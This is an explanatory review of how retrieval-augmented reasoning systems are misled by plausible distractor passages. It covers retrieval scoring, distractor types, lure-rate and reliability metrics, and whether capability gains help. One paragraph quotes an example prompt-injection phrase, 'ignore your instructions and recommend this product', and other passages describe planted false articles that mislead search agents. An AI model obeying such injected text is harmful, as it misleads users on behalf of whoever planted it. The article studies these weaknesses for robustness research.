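# Retrieval-augmented reasoning systems and misleading but plausible distractors: do capability gains make them more reliable?

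## How these systems work and what a plausible distractor is

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for the best matches to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, as do help desks that answer from a company's manuals and tools that summarise scientific papers. If the model also writes out reasoning before it answers, the system is a retrieval-augmented reasoning system.

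A retrieval-augmented reasoning system depends on the documents it retrieves, and some of them look right but support a wrong answer. Researchers call such passages distractors. Search is improving, models are getting larger and reasoning at greater length, and the newest systems search on their own. Researchers disagree about whether these gains make the systems harder or easier to mislead.

The method dates from 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a text generator of 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. The combination correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a test made of questions that people typed into Google. The best model that answered from memory alone, with about 11 billion parameters, got 36.6%. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that added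 sentences could mislead question-answering systems. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed the same for large language models, with no retrieval involved, by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. With a standard step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved fewer problems when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was about something unrelated, such as a neighbour's shoe size (80.7%). OpenAI retired that model long ago, so the figures don't describe current models, but the weakness lasted at least into 2025. That year, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) placed distractors at controlled points in synthetic arithmetic problems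 and found language models still significantly sensitive to them.

### One question through the system

Suppose someone asks what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. It was $9.00 an hour, and it rose to $10.00 on 1 January 2016.

The system cuts its documents into passages before it receives a question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The system then uses the question as a query, either word for word or after a model has rewritten it. A component called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the query, which it can do in two ways.

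The older way counts words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from every query word t that occurs in a document D. In the form that *Latent Terms* (2026) gives, it reads:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D)·(k₁ + 1) / (f(t, D) + k₁·K), where K = 1 − b + b·|D| / avgdl

Here f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and IDF(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer across the collection, so "California" counts for more than "the". The constant k₁ makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before. The constant b offsets the advantage long documents get from their length (|D| is the length of the document, avgdl the average). With k₁ = 1.2, the low end of the range that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as typical, and a document of average length, a word that occurs five times counts about 1.8 times as much as a word that occurs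 once, and no amount of repetition takes it past 2.2 times. BM25 is good at matching exact names and numbers but bad at paraphrase. For example, a passage about "the pay floor in the Golden State" shares almost no words with the query.

Dense retrieval copes with paraphrase. A neural network, the encoder, turns the query into a list of several hundred numbers or more, called an embedding, and another encoder (or the same one) does this for every passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a passage z for a query x is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

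score(x, z) = q(x) · d(z)

The system computes the passage embeddings in advance, which makes it practical to search millions of passages at once. Running both methods and merging their results is now standard practice, according to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026).

The next step is the reranker, a model that typically reads the query and one passage together and gives the pair a new score. It is too slow to run on millions of passages, so it scores only the top results from the previous step. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested a pipeline in which the reranker reordered the first 25 results and the top 5 or 10 went into the prompt, the text the language model works from.

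The language model that answers from these passages is the reader model. If retrieval succeeds, its prompt contains a gold passage, one that states the correct answer. The reader can also draw on what it retains from training. For example, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A model with test-time reasoning writes out its thinking before it answers. It might note that one passage gives the rate for 2016, another gives the rate for 2015, and the question is about 2015. Its answer often includes citations that link each claim to a passage. A citation lets the user find the source of a claim but does not guarantee that the source applies. Here, "$10.00" would be wrong even with a link to a genuine official page, because that page gives the 2016 rate.

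A search agent is a model that goes through this loop many times, writing its own queries, choosing which pages to read and deciding when to stop. For the payslip question, it might search for "California minimum wage history", open a page, notice that the table starts in 2016, search again with the year in the query, and stop once two pages agree. Each round gives the agent a chance to correct the last one, but also builds on it. An agent that has picked up $10.00 from the first page may put "$10.00" into its next query, and the retriever will then return pages that contain that figure.

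### Why a near miss can outrank the answer

Neither retrieval formula measures whether a passage is true or applies to the question. BM25 compares words, while a dense retriever compares embeddings and computes each passage's embedding before the question is asked. A page on California's 2016 minimum wage shares almost every word and most of its meaning with a query about the 2015 wage. Whether it ranks above the 2015 page can depend on small differences, such as how long each page is or how often it repeats "minimum wage".

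Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured this problem using tables. In their illustration, the question is which supplier had deliveries overdue by more than two weeks in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, but a table for the wrong period scores 0.89 because it contains the figure "14 days", which means nearly the same as "two weeks". Over 209 questions, the best dense retriever ranked a table from the right family of near-copies first 67.0% of the time, but ranked the one table that could answer the question first only 18.2% of the time. Within the right family, it therefore picked the right table about one time in four, roughly the same as chance. The researchers had made these near-copies on purpose, but the gap was wider on a smaller set of naturally occurring tables, where one retriever found the right family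 for 94.8% of questions and the right table for 14.3%. Adding a reranking step that judged whether each table could answer the question raised the 18.2% to 57.4%, so most of the gap is avoidable.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, varied one surface feature at a time and found that dense retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the key sentence at the start, repeated the name in the question, or spelled it exactly the same way. They then combined several of these features in a contrived worst case. For a question about the publisher of the video game Assassin's Creed Unity, one document merely repeated the title and mentioned the mixed reviews, while the other stated that Ubisoft published the game, in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. Across 250 such pairs, none of the eight retrievers scored the document with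 the answer higher more than 8% of the time. When two documents differed only in whether the key sentence held the answer, the better retrievers did score the one with the answer higher, though often by a smaller margin than the surface features produced.

*NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) used even more artificial distractors, strings of gibberish optimized only for similarity to a query. Across seven datasets and five retrievers, they frequently outscored the best relevant passage, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that a passage is even meaningful. Dates are a more ordinary weakness. *TEMPS* (2026) added a separate time component to several embedding models, which improved every model's ranking on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. This suggests that ordinary embeddings don't separate dates such as 2015 and 2016 well.

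A passage's ranking can depend on the answer it names as well as on its resemblance to the query. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) built pairs of passages that differed only in the answer they named. All eight dense retrievers they tested tended to score a passage higher when the language model inside the retriever rated its answer as more likely. The tendency was weaker but still present when the passage with the more likely answer was about a different relation from the one in the query. If a fact has changed since training, this bias can favor a passage with the outdated answer.

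### Four kinds of distractor

A distractor is a passage in the model's input that does not support the correct answer and may draw the model to a wrong one. For the two most dangerous kinds, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, give exact definitions. They treat a passage as a claim with a scope (which entity, time and place) and a value. The claim is true if the value is correct for the claim's own scope. It is in scope if that scope is the one the question asks about. A gold passage is both. An out-of-scope passage is true but concerns another year, another state or another person of the same name. A false in-scope passage concerns the right thing and gets it wrong. Minimum wages in American states are among their own test material, and the payslip question shows the differences:

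| Passage | Sample sentence | True? | Wrong answer it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | "On 1 January 2015 California's minimum wage was $9.00 an hour." | Yes | None |
| Random | "Honeybees dance to show where the nectar is." | Yes | None |
| On-topic without an answer | "California sets its own minimum wage, above the federal one." | Yes | None |
| Out-of-scope | "On 1 January 2016 California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour." | Yes | $10.00 |
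| False in-scope | "On 1 January 2015 California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour." | No | $10.00 |

A model can tell that the out-of-scope sentence doesn't apply by reading its date. The false sentence contains no such clue, so to catch the error the model needs a second source, its own memory or some reason to doubt the publisher. It therefore makes sense to treat the two separately. In a matched test by Wang and colleagues, the false passages misled small open models considerably more often than the out-of-scope ones. A retriever can barely distinguish the false sentence from the gold one, because they share every word except the amount.

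*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier experiments in which random passages did little harm. Passages that resemble the question, called hard negatives, cause the harm. Related text can also occasionally help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), the model Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence saying that people in Argentina speak the language of something. It leaned towards "love" and "football", but adding a true sentence about Russian in Russia was enough to move it to "Spanish".

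Some passages don't fit the scheme well, such as distractors Amiraz and colleagues also wrote that mention a wrong answer without asserting it, in a hypothetical, a denial or a hedge. One of their questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The prompt included a passage linking the song to the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and another calling it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model from 2024, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

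False in-scope passages may be written by mistake or planted deliberately. When Fayyaz and colleagues inserted a false fact into documents built to score well, GPT-4o and its smaller version answered less accurately than with no document at all. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which a document contains commands, such as a web page containing "ignore your instructions and recommend this product". The defence is to stop the model from following instructions in documents. A distractor contains no instructions, so a model with this defence would still have to judge whether the sentence about $10.00 is true.

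### Measuring the damage

The basic measures are two accuracies. Clean accuracy, A0, is the share of questions the system answers correctly when no distractor is present. Accuracy under distractors, A1, is the share it answers correctly when an effective distractor is present, one strong enough to move some answers. There are two common ways to express the loss:

points lost = A0 − A1

share of accuracy retained = A1 / A0

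Shi and colleagues called the share of accuracy a model retains when distractors are added "normalized accuracy". This measure can rank methods differently from points lost. Code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% to 72.4% with a worked example in the prompt, and from 44.0% to 29.0% with only the instruction to think step by step. It lost more points with the worked example (22.6 against 15.0) but retained a larger share of its accuracy (76% against 66%). A weak system has fewer points to lose, so comparing weak and strong models only by points lost favors the weak ones.

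An average can also hide inconsistency. Shi and colleagues made many altered versions of each problem, and when given the worked example, the model solved every tested version of only 6% of the problems.

Neither accuracy shows whether a wrong answer came from the distractor. For that, Wang and colleagues use the lure rate. Let B be the set of questions a model answers correctly with no context at all. Then

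lure rate = (questions in B on which misleading context moves the model to the planted wrong answer) / (all questions in B)

The restriction to B makes it likely that the model knew the answer and that the passage changed its response. It also means that the lure rates of any two models cover slightly different questions, since B contained between 388 and 512 of the 959 questions, depending on the model.

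Then there is abstention, when the system declines to answer because the evidence is missing or in conflict. A lure rate can fall because a model has learned to see through distractors, or because it has stopped answering. Wang and colleagues ran into this when they told their models to answer only from passages that apply to the question and otherwise to abstain. With an out-of-scope passage as the only context, the results on questions the models could answer from memory were:

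| Outcome | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Misled to the planted answer | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The instruction halved the rate in the middle row, and the models were following it when they abstained, but most of the correct answers were lost too. Even with a gold passage as the only context, where abstaining was a mistake, correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. The three rates need to be reported together because any one of them can improve while another gets worse. All six models tested were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 32 billion parameters and any separate thinking mode switched off. No frontier models from 2026 were tested. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were used only to help prepare and screen the questions.

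The last measure is calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Even if such a system is often wrong, users can at least tell which answers to doubt. Distractors threaten calibration too, because a plausible passage can raise confidence in a wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues gave models a single passage that did not contain the answer and told them to abstain if it did not help. The probability that a model would answer anyway clustered near 0 and 1, which they interpreted as a tendency to respond with high confidence even when wrong.

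### From two accuracies to overall reliability

A user cares about all questions together, those with distractors and those without. Let e, the exposure rate, be the share of real questions on which the system meets an effective distractor. On the remaining share, 1 − e, the system is right with frequency A0, and on the exposed share with frequency A1. Overall reliability is the weighted sum:

R = (1 − e)·A0 + e·A1 = A0 − e·(A0 − A1)

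Reliability thus starts at A0 and falls in a straight line as exposure rises, and the slope of the line is the points lost. For two systems X and Y, setting the two expressions equal and solving for e gives the exposure rate at which they tie:

e* = (A0ˣ − A0ʸ) / [(A0ˣ − A0ʸ) + (A1ʸ − A1ˣ)]

In an invented example, system X scores 90% on clean questions and 50% on questions with distractors, while system Y scores 80% and 65%. X leads by 10 points on clean questions and trails by 15 on the others, so their overall scores are equal when the share of questions with distractors is e* = 10 / (10 + 15) = 40%.

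| Exposure rate e | R of system X | R of system Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 82% | 77% |
| 40% | 74% | 74% |
| 60% | 66% | 71% |

Above a 40% exposure rate, Y is more reliable than X, although X has the better clean score. The ranking can reverse like this only if X scores higher on clean questions and lower on questions with distractors. Suppose a third invented system scores 95% on clean questions and 70% on questions with distractors. It loses 25 points to distractors, compared with 15 for Y, but still beats Y at every exposure rate. A larger drop under distractors therefore doesn't prove that a more capable system is less reliable. It is less reliable only if its A1 is below the other system's and distractors are common enough to outweigh its lead on clean questions.

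R also counts an abstention as a wrong answer. A system that answers 26% of questions wrongly therefore gets the same 74% as one that answers 6% wrongly and abstains on 20%, though most people would prefer the second system in a pharmacy.

The formula is exact if A0 and A1 are measured on the questions that actually fall in each group, with or without distractors. Laboratory figures usually come from testing one set of questions both ways, so using them in the formula assumes that questions which attract distractors are no harder than the rest. That assumption is doubtful, because a question about a wage that changes every January is more likely to turn up outdated but plausible answers than a question about a country's capital.

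Few studies have estimated e. Cuconasu and colleagues came closest to a count, using a measure introduced by Amiraz and colleagues. The measure is the probability that a model fails to abstain when instructed to either answer from a single irrelevant passage or abstain. They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability exceeded 0.8. On three public question sets, with Qwen 2.5 7B (a small open model from 2024) as the judge, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results of dense retrieval. That figure probably overstates the harm, since adding a hard distractor next to a gold passage lowered the same model's accuracy by only about 6 points in a controlled test. Nobody seems to have published the same count for a frontier model of 2026.

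For a search agent, e also depends on how many pages the agent reads. If each page had an independent 5% chance of containing an effective distractor (another invented figure), an agent that read 20 pages would encounter at least one on 64% of questions, though it would also have 20 chances to find a gold passage.

A better retriever can raise or lower exposure. It may push near misses out of the top ten results, or it may replace weak distractors with persuasive ones, as Amiraz, Cuconasu and their colleagues observed. Suppose system Y gets a new retriever that lifts its clean accuracy from 80% to 84% and leaves its accuracy under distractors at 65%. Reliability rises from 75.5% to 82.1% if exposure falls from 30% to 10%, but drops to 72.6% if exposure doubles to 60%. On a benchmark without distractors, accuracy would rise by four points in both cases.

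## Three views on what capability gains do to reliability

A more capable system answers more clean questions correctly. Whether it is more reliable overall also depends on accuracy under distractors and on the exposure rate. For small changes, the formula for overall reliability gives:

ΔR ≈ (1 − e)·ΔA0 + e·ΔA1 − (A0 − A1)·Δe

Δ is the change in each quantity. Because of the last term, the hypothetical retriever upgrade could raise clean accuracy and still lower reliability when exposure doubled.

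Researchers agree that clean accuracy is rising but disagree about A1 and e. Some argue that capability protects a system from distractors, some that it makes the system more vulnerable to them, and others that robustness to them is separate from capability.

### Capability protects

The case for protection combines claims from several research groups:

1. A more capable model knows more answers before it reads anything, so it can check a passage against its memory.
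2. It is also better calibrated and better at picking out the useful passage among several.
3. With more time to reason, or a chance to search again, it can compare sources and notice contradictions.
4. These abilities come with general progress and need no special training against distractors.
5. Accuracy under distractors therefore rises along with clean accuracy.

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue for the second and fourth of these. They compared methods of training models to handle noisy or irrelevant documents, and found that the choice of method mattered much less for newer models. On one set of trivia questions, the gap between the best and worst of four methods shrank from 14.65 to 4.36 points. In their view, this is because powerful models are "inherently" better calibrated and learn to focus on the right document even from simple training. They advise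 developers to build simpler systems as models improve.

The claim about reasoning comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, more time to think while under attack. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, "with important exceptions", even though the models had not been trained against those attacks. Adversarial attacks are a broader class than distractors, so the result only partly carries over.

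This view also applies to retrieval. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company NAVER added misleading AI-written pages to a document collection. These pages filled up to 24% of the top ten places when BM25 ranked the results, but less than 0.1% when a small language model did. If that holds generally, better ranking lowers e. On this view, A0 and A1 both rise, e stays level or falls, and overall reliability improves.

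But knowing the answer often doesn't help a model resist misleading context. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, correctly answered 91.5% of a set of questions from memory, but only 42.0% with misleading context, even though the prompt told it to put the truth first and to be sceptical of the context. When larger models do resist, it may be because retrieved text influences them less, whether it is right or wrong. *M4-RAG* (2025), a study of questions that involve images, found that poor retrieval misled larger models less, but good retrieval also corrected them less. Such a model might ignore both a false passage about the 2015 minimum wage and a true one about a rise that came after its training.

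Defenders of the protection view can answer that memory is only the first safeguard. A stronger system could also find a second source and compare the two, which Qwen2.5-14B had no chance to do. Wang and colleagues measure the two safeguards separately. Their lure rate, measured with a misleading passage as the only context, tests memory. Their residual lure rate tests comparison between sources. It is limited to questions that a model answers correctly both from memory and from the gold passage alone, and it measures how often the model still chooses the planted answer when it sees the gold and misleading passages together. They test both passage orders in case position matters.

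Search agents can compare sources, but the results so far are discouraging. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it had unlimited access to truthful articles. The protection argument depends most on agents noticing contradictions and searching further, which these models from 2024 and 2025 rarely did. Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on a 2026 frontier model.

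### Capability exposes

Amiraz and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because retrievers "will grow stronger with time, resulting in passages with a larger distracting effect". Others have made similar claims about reasoning and agents. Together they give this argument:

1. A stronger retriever filters out the obviously wrong passages, so the wrong ones that remain are convincing.
2. A passage that fools the retriever is likely to fool the reader model as well.
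3. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to build on a distractor.
4. Relying on outside sources stops a model from inventing facts, but also makes it accept false ones.
5. Better systems therefore meet more effective distractors, or lose more accuracy to the ones they meet.

On this view, clean accuracy can rise as capability grows, but e also rises, A1 falls, or both. Overall reliability falls only if the resulting loss outweighs the gain on clean questions.

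*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes settings in which the gold passage reached the prompt more often but the answers got worse. It suggests that the extra context also brought in irrelevant or competing evidence. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. They also found that an agent with tools did better than the same model without tools on clean inputs but worse on noisy ones, partly because, they argue, it trusted tool output too much.

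Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, call the conflict in the fourth premise the "Grounding Paradox". Deferring to external sources reduces hallucination but lets anyone who can alter those sources mislead the agent. This trade-off bears on capability gains only if those gains make models defer more, and the finding in *M4-RAG* that larger models rely more on memory suggests the opposite.

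The best evidence against the exposure argument comes from ordinary retrieval, where nobody has planted distractors. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan et al., 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on documents that standard retrievers returned. Every model scored above 75% on each of three measures: whether retrieval does at least as well as memory, whether more documents do at least as well as fewer, and whether performance holds when the documents are reordered. Switching reasoning off made the GPT and Qwen models less robust, even on simple questions, whereas it should have made them more robust if reasoning mainly elaborated errors.

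The high scores may overstate robustness. Under right-or-wrong scoring, retrieval cannot worsen an answer that a model already gets wrong from memory, so every such question counts as robust on the first measure. Most of the questions also drew on curated collections such as Wikipedia, where false passages are presumably rare, so the scores may reflect how rarely distractors appeared more than how accurately the models answered when they did.

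Cao and colleagues' result on reasoning is harder to explain away, but it doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues. Cao and colleagues compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Lee and colleagues compared shorter reasoning with longer. Accuracy under distractors could rise with some reasoning and then fall as the reasoning gets longer.

Yu and colleagues' language-model ranker poses a second problem for the exposure argument because it kept misleading pages out. But those pages were written without using real pages as sources. When the team generated articles from real search results, AI-written pages made up two thirds of the collection and about 80% of the ranker's top ten. These articles were correct more often than the original pages, so the answers didn't get worse. A false article produced the same way might rank as highly, but the team did not test that.

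### Robustness as a separate property

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the broadest case for separation. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering, and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all of which they call "independent of raw capability". Applied to distractors, the argument is:

1. Standard benchmarks reward correct answers under clean conditions.
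2. A developer can raise those scores without changing how a system behaves when its evidence is bad.
3. A system with lower clean accuracy can therefore be more accurate under distractors than a stronger one.
4. Training and system design aimed at distractors can raise accuracy under distractors by themselves.
5. A1 therefore follows training and design, and A0 does not predict it.

The prediction for e is similar, because exposure depends on which sources a system admits and how it ranks them, and a more capable reader model doesn't change either.

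Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months. These models are newer than those in most distractor tests, but Rabanser and colleagues tested them with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions, not distractors, and excluded deliberate attacks. Applying their results here assumes that distractors affect models in the same way as these disturbances.

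Lee and colleagues found that adding hard-negative distractors reversed the ranking of two 2025 models on an average of 11 test sets, three of them retrieval tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 72.0 to 50.2. Amiraz and colleagues raised a model's accuracy by up to 7.5% by fine-tuning it (training it further) on especially distracting passages instead of conventional data.

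Zhan and colleagues found something narrower, that resistance to false content and resistance to navigational traps, such as loops of fake citations, are "distinct capabilities". Either could still depend on general ability. The agents they tested used models from 2024.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that sufficient capability would make reliability redundant, since a system that succeeds at every task under all conditions is robust by definition. Their own results partly support this objection. Robustness, calibration and safety generally improved with model size, although consistency often got worse. Lee and colleagues' averages also give it some support. The four models with the best clean scores also had the four best scores with hard negatives, and the other three kept their order. In that small sample, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under distractors fairly well,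 despite the reversal at the top.

The way researchers measure robustness can also make it look more independent of capability than it is. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of normal accuracy that a system keeps under a disturbance, capped at 1. If a system improves from 60% to 80% on clean questions and from 30% to 40% under distractors, its score stays at 0.5, even though it answers more questions correctly under distractors. Cao and colleagues call robustness "orthogonal to task performance", but they recognize that a model that is always wrong can get a perfect robustness score, so they also report robustness multiplied by accuracy.

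A defender of separation can reply that a correlation between size and robustness doesn't show that size causes robustness. Developers may give their largest and newest models the most reliability training. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably, while consistency and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had improved little. They took this as a sign that developers had deliberately worked on calibration and safety. If general ability were responsible, all four should have improved together.

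Ding and colleagues' comparison raises the same difficulty. Two of their main models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, are almost the same size, so size can't explain much of the difference between them. Better training made the newer model both more accurate and more robust. Whether that counts as a gain in capability or as the effect of training depends partly on the definition of capability, and some of the disagreement between the protection and separation views is about that definition.

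*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests how the other two views might be compatible. It found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Robustness training would then determine how much protection a model gets from later gains in reasoning. The experiments used attacks, including altered images, so it is still a conjecture that the finding applies to distractors.

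### Which claims conflict

Many claims that sound opposed can both be true, because a stronger system can lose more points to distractors and still be more accurate than a weaker one. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 lost 46.9 points, twice as many as the older GPT-4o, which fell from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 still finished with higher accuracy and kept 28% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 is therefore more fragile when judged by points lost but more robust when judged by A1.

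A system can also be more accurate without being better calibrated. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found GPT-4o more resilient than Llama-3.1, but both became more confident in wrong answers as the share of misleading passages grew. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made small open models more robust to attack, but less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning. Better retrievers could also return more persuasive distractors while better readers learn to resist them, in which case e and A1 would both rise.

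The real conflicts between the views appear when the conditions are fixed. One is whether general capability gains usually raise A1 when the questions and distractors stay the same. Another is whether a better retriever raises or lowers exposure when the document collection and reader stay the same. And if systems with equal clean accuracy differ widely under distractors depending on their training, then clean accuracy is a poor guide to A1, as the separation view holds.

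A single reversal settles little. The one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b refutes the claim that the stronger system always stays ahead, but leaves room for a general tendency. Even there, if the averages are treated as accuracies, gpt-oss-120b would be more reliable overall only at an exposure rate above about 73%. The three views make different predictions on five points:

| Disputed point | Capability protects | Capability exposes | Robustness is separate |
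|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and size | Misleading passages sway larger and better-informed models less often, so A1 rises | Models defer to documents even when they know better, so A1 stays flat or falls | Models with the same A0 differ widely in A1, depending on their training |
| Retrieval | Better ranking keeps near misses out, so e falls | The wrong passages that remain are more convincing, so e rises | e depends on source selection and on whether developers train the ranker to reject near misses |
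| Reasoning length | Longer reasoning exposes contradictions, so A1 rises | Longer reasoning builds on the distractor, so A1 falls | Longer reasoning raises A1 mainly in models that have learned to question passages |
| Autonomous search | Agents look for more sources when evidence conflicts, so A1 rises | Agents meet more distractors and carry errors from step to step, so e rises and A1 falls | Agents check sources only if their training or design makes them do so |
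| Separate training for robustness | The benefit shrinks as models improve | The need grows as distractors become more convincing | The training raises A1 in weak and strong models alike, with little effect on A0 |

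## Whether knowing more protects a model from misleading passages

A reader model computes a probability for each possible next word, and both its memory and the passage affect that calculation. It has no separate step for checking the passage against its memory. If memory makes "$9.00" more likely and the passage contains "$10.00", the answer depends on which influence is stronger.

A model is usually right to follow the passage it is given, and one that always relied on its memory would lose the accuracy that correct passages add. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six then-current models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news and other subjects. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% when given a document that contained the right answer. On news stories from March 2024, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

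Ideally, a model would weigh its confidence in its own answer against the reliability of the source. Let M be the answer from memory and P the answer in the passage. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of P against M after reading = (odds before reading) × Pr(passage states P, if P is true) / Pr(passage states P, if M is true)

In an invented case, a model gives $9.00 an 80% chance of being the right wage and $10.00 a 5% chance, then reads a page that says $10.00. If such pages are right 95% of the time and a tenth of their errors give this figure, the odds favour $10.00 by about 12 to 1, and the model should change its answer. If the pages are right 70% of the time and their errors always give the next year's wage, $10.00, the odds favour $9.00 by about 7 to 1. The page says the same thing in both cases, so to tell them apart the model needs to know something about the publisher or about the mistakes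 people usually make.

### False passages and out-of-scope passages

Wang and colleagues wrote 959 multiple-choice questions to compare out-of-scope and false passages directly. The questions concern minimum wages, facts that change with time or place, and things that share a name. For each question, the out-of-scope passage and the false one support the same wrong answer, as the two $10.00 sentences about California do, so any difference in their effect comes from the passages.

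The table shows results, averaged over the six open models, on questions the models could already answer from memory. The rows with two passages include only questions that the models also answered correctly from the gold passage alone.

| Passages, in the order shown | Correct | Planted wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
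| Gold, then out-of-scope | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Out-of-scope, then gold | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Gold, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False, then gold | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |

OLMo-2-13B distorts the first row because it chose the planted answer on 72.8% of its known questions after reading an out-of-scope passage, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%.

Adding the gold passage almost eliminated the harm from out-of-scope passages, bringing the average over both orders down to 0.9%. This makes sense because the two passages don't contradict each other. A wage of $9.00 in 2015 and one of $10.00 in 2016 are both correct, and the model only has to pick the one with the right date. With a false passage, the average was still 21.0%, even though the model's memory and the gold passage both supported the correct answer on these questions.

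Most of those errors occurred when the false passage came before the gold passage. It misled the models about ten times as often in that order as in the reverse, and all six models showed the effect. Wang and colleagues put the passages after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and they cannot tell whether being first or being closest mattered. A retrieval system that lists passages by rank would give the advantage to the higher-ranked passage. Shah and Ozgur's false article had the same advantage at the top of the agent's search results.

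### Recognising a mismatch and acting on it

Each out-of-scope passage in this test stated its own date, place or entity. To check whether the models noticed the mismatch, Wang and colleagues asked them, in separate requests covering 200 of the questions, whether each passage concerned the same thing as the question, regardless of whether it was true. The models correctly accepted every gold passage and 96.0% of the false ones, but recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable.

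Models were misled less often when they recognized that a passage was out of scope. They chose the planted answer on 66.1% of known questions where they had judged the out-of-scope passage applicable, and on 20.3% where they had correctly rejected it. Judging and answering were separate requests, so a model may have noticed the mismatch in one and missed it in the other. Larger models were not consistently better at recognizing out-of-scope passages. Gemma-3-12B rejected 194 of the 200 and Qwen3-14B rejected 179, but Qwen3-32B rejected only 91.

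Larger commercial models also have trouble with true but misleading statements. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about Iran in Farsi and English, each with a hint that is true but does not answer it. For example, the answer to one question was that the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife was Swiss, while the hint described his second marriage, to a German student. The hints reduced accuracy by 25% on average across nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models often followed hints that they did not rate as true when asked about them separately. Claude, for instance, rated 66.2% of the English hints "uncertain".

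As a remedy, Wang and colleagues told the models to use only passages that apply. The same instruction also told them not to correct a passage from outside knowledge, so it helped little when a false passage appeared on its own, where the lure rate fell only from 75.4% to 69.4%. A model that chose the planted answer in that case was following the instruction.

The instruction called for abstention when a false and a gold passage were both present, because the passages conflicted. In that case, it reduced the share of planted answers from 21.0% to 12.6%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers from 77.1% to 42.3%. Correct answers fell from 98.8% to 93.8% even when the gold passage appeared with an out-of-scope passage that didn't conflict with it. Compliance also varied widely between models. When given a false and a gold passage, Gemma-3-12B abstained on 99.4% of questions and Qwen3-32B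 on 7.2%.

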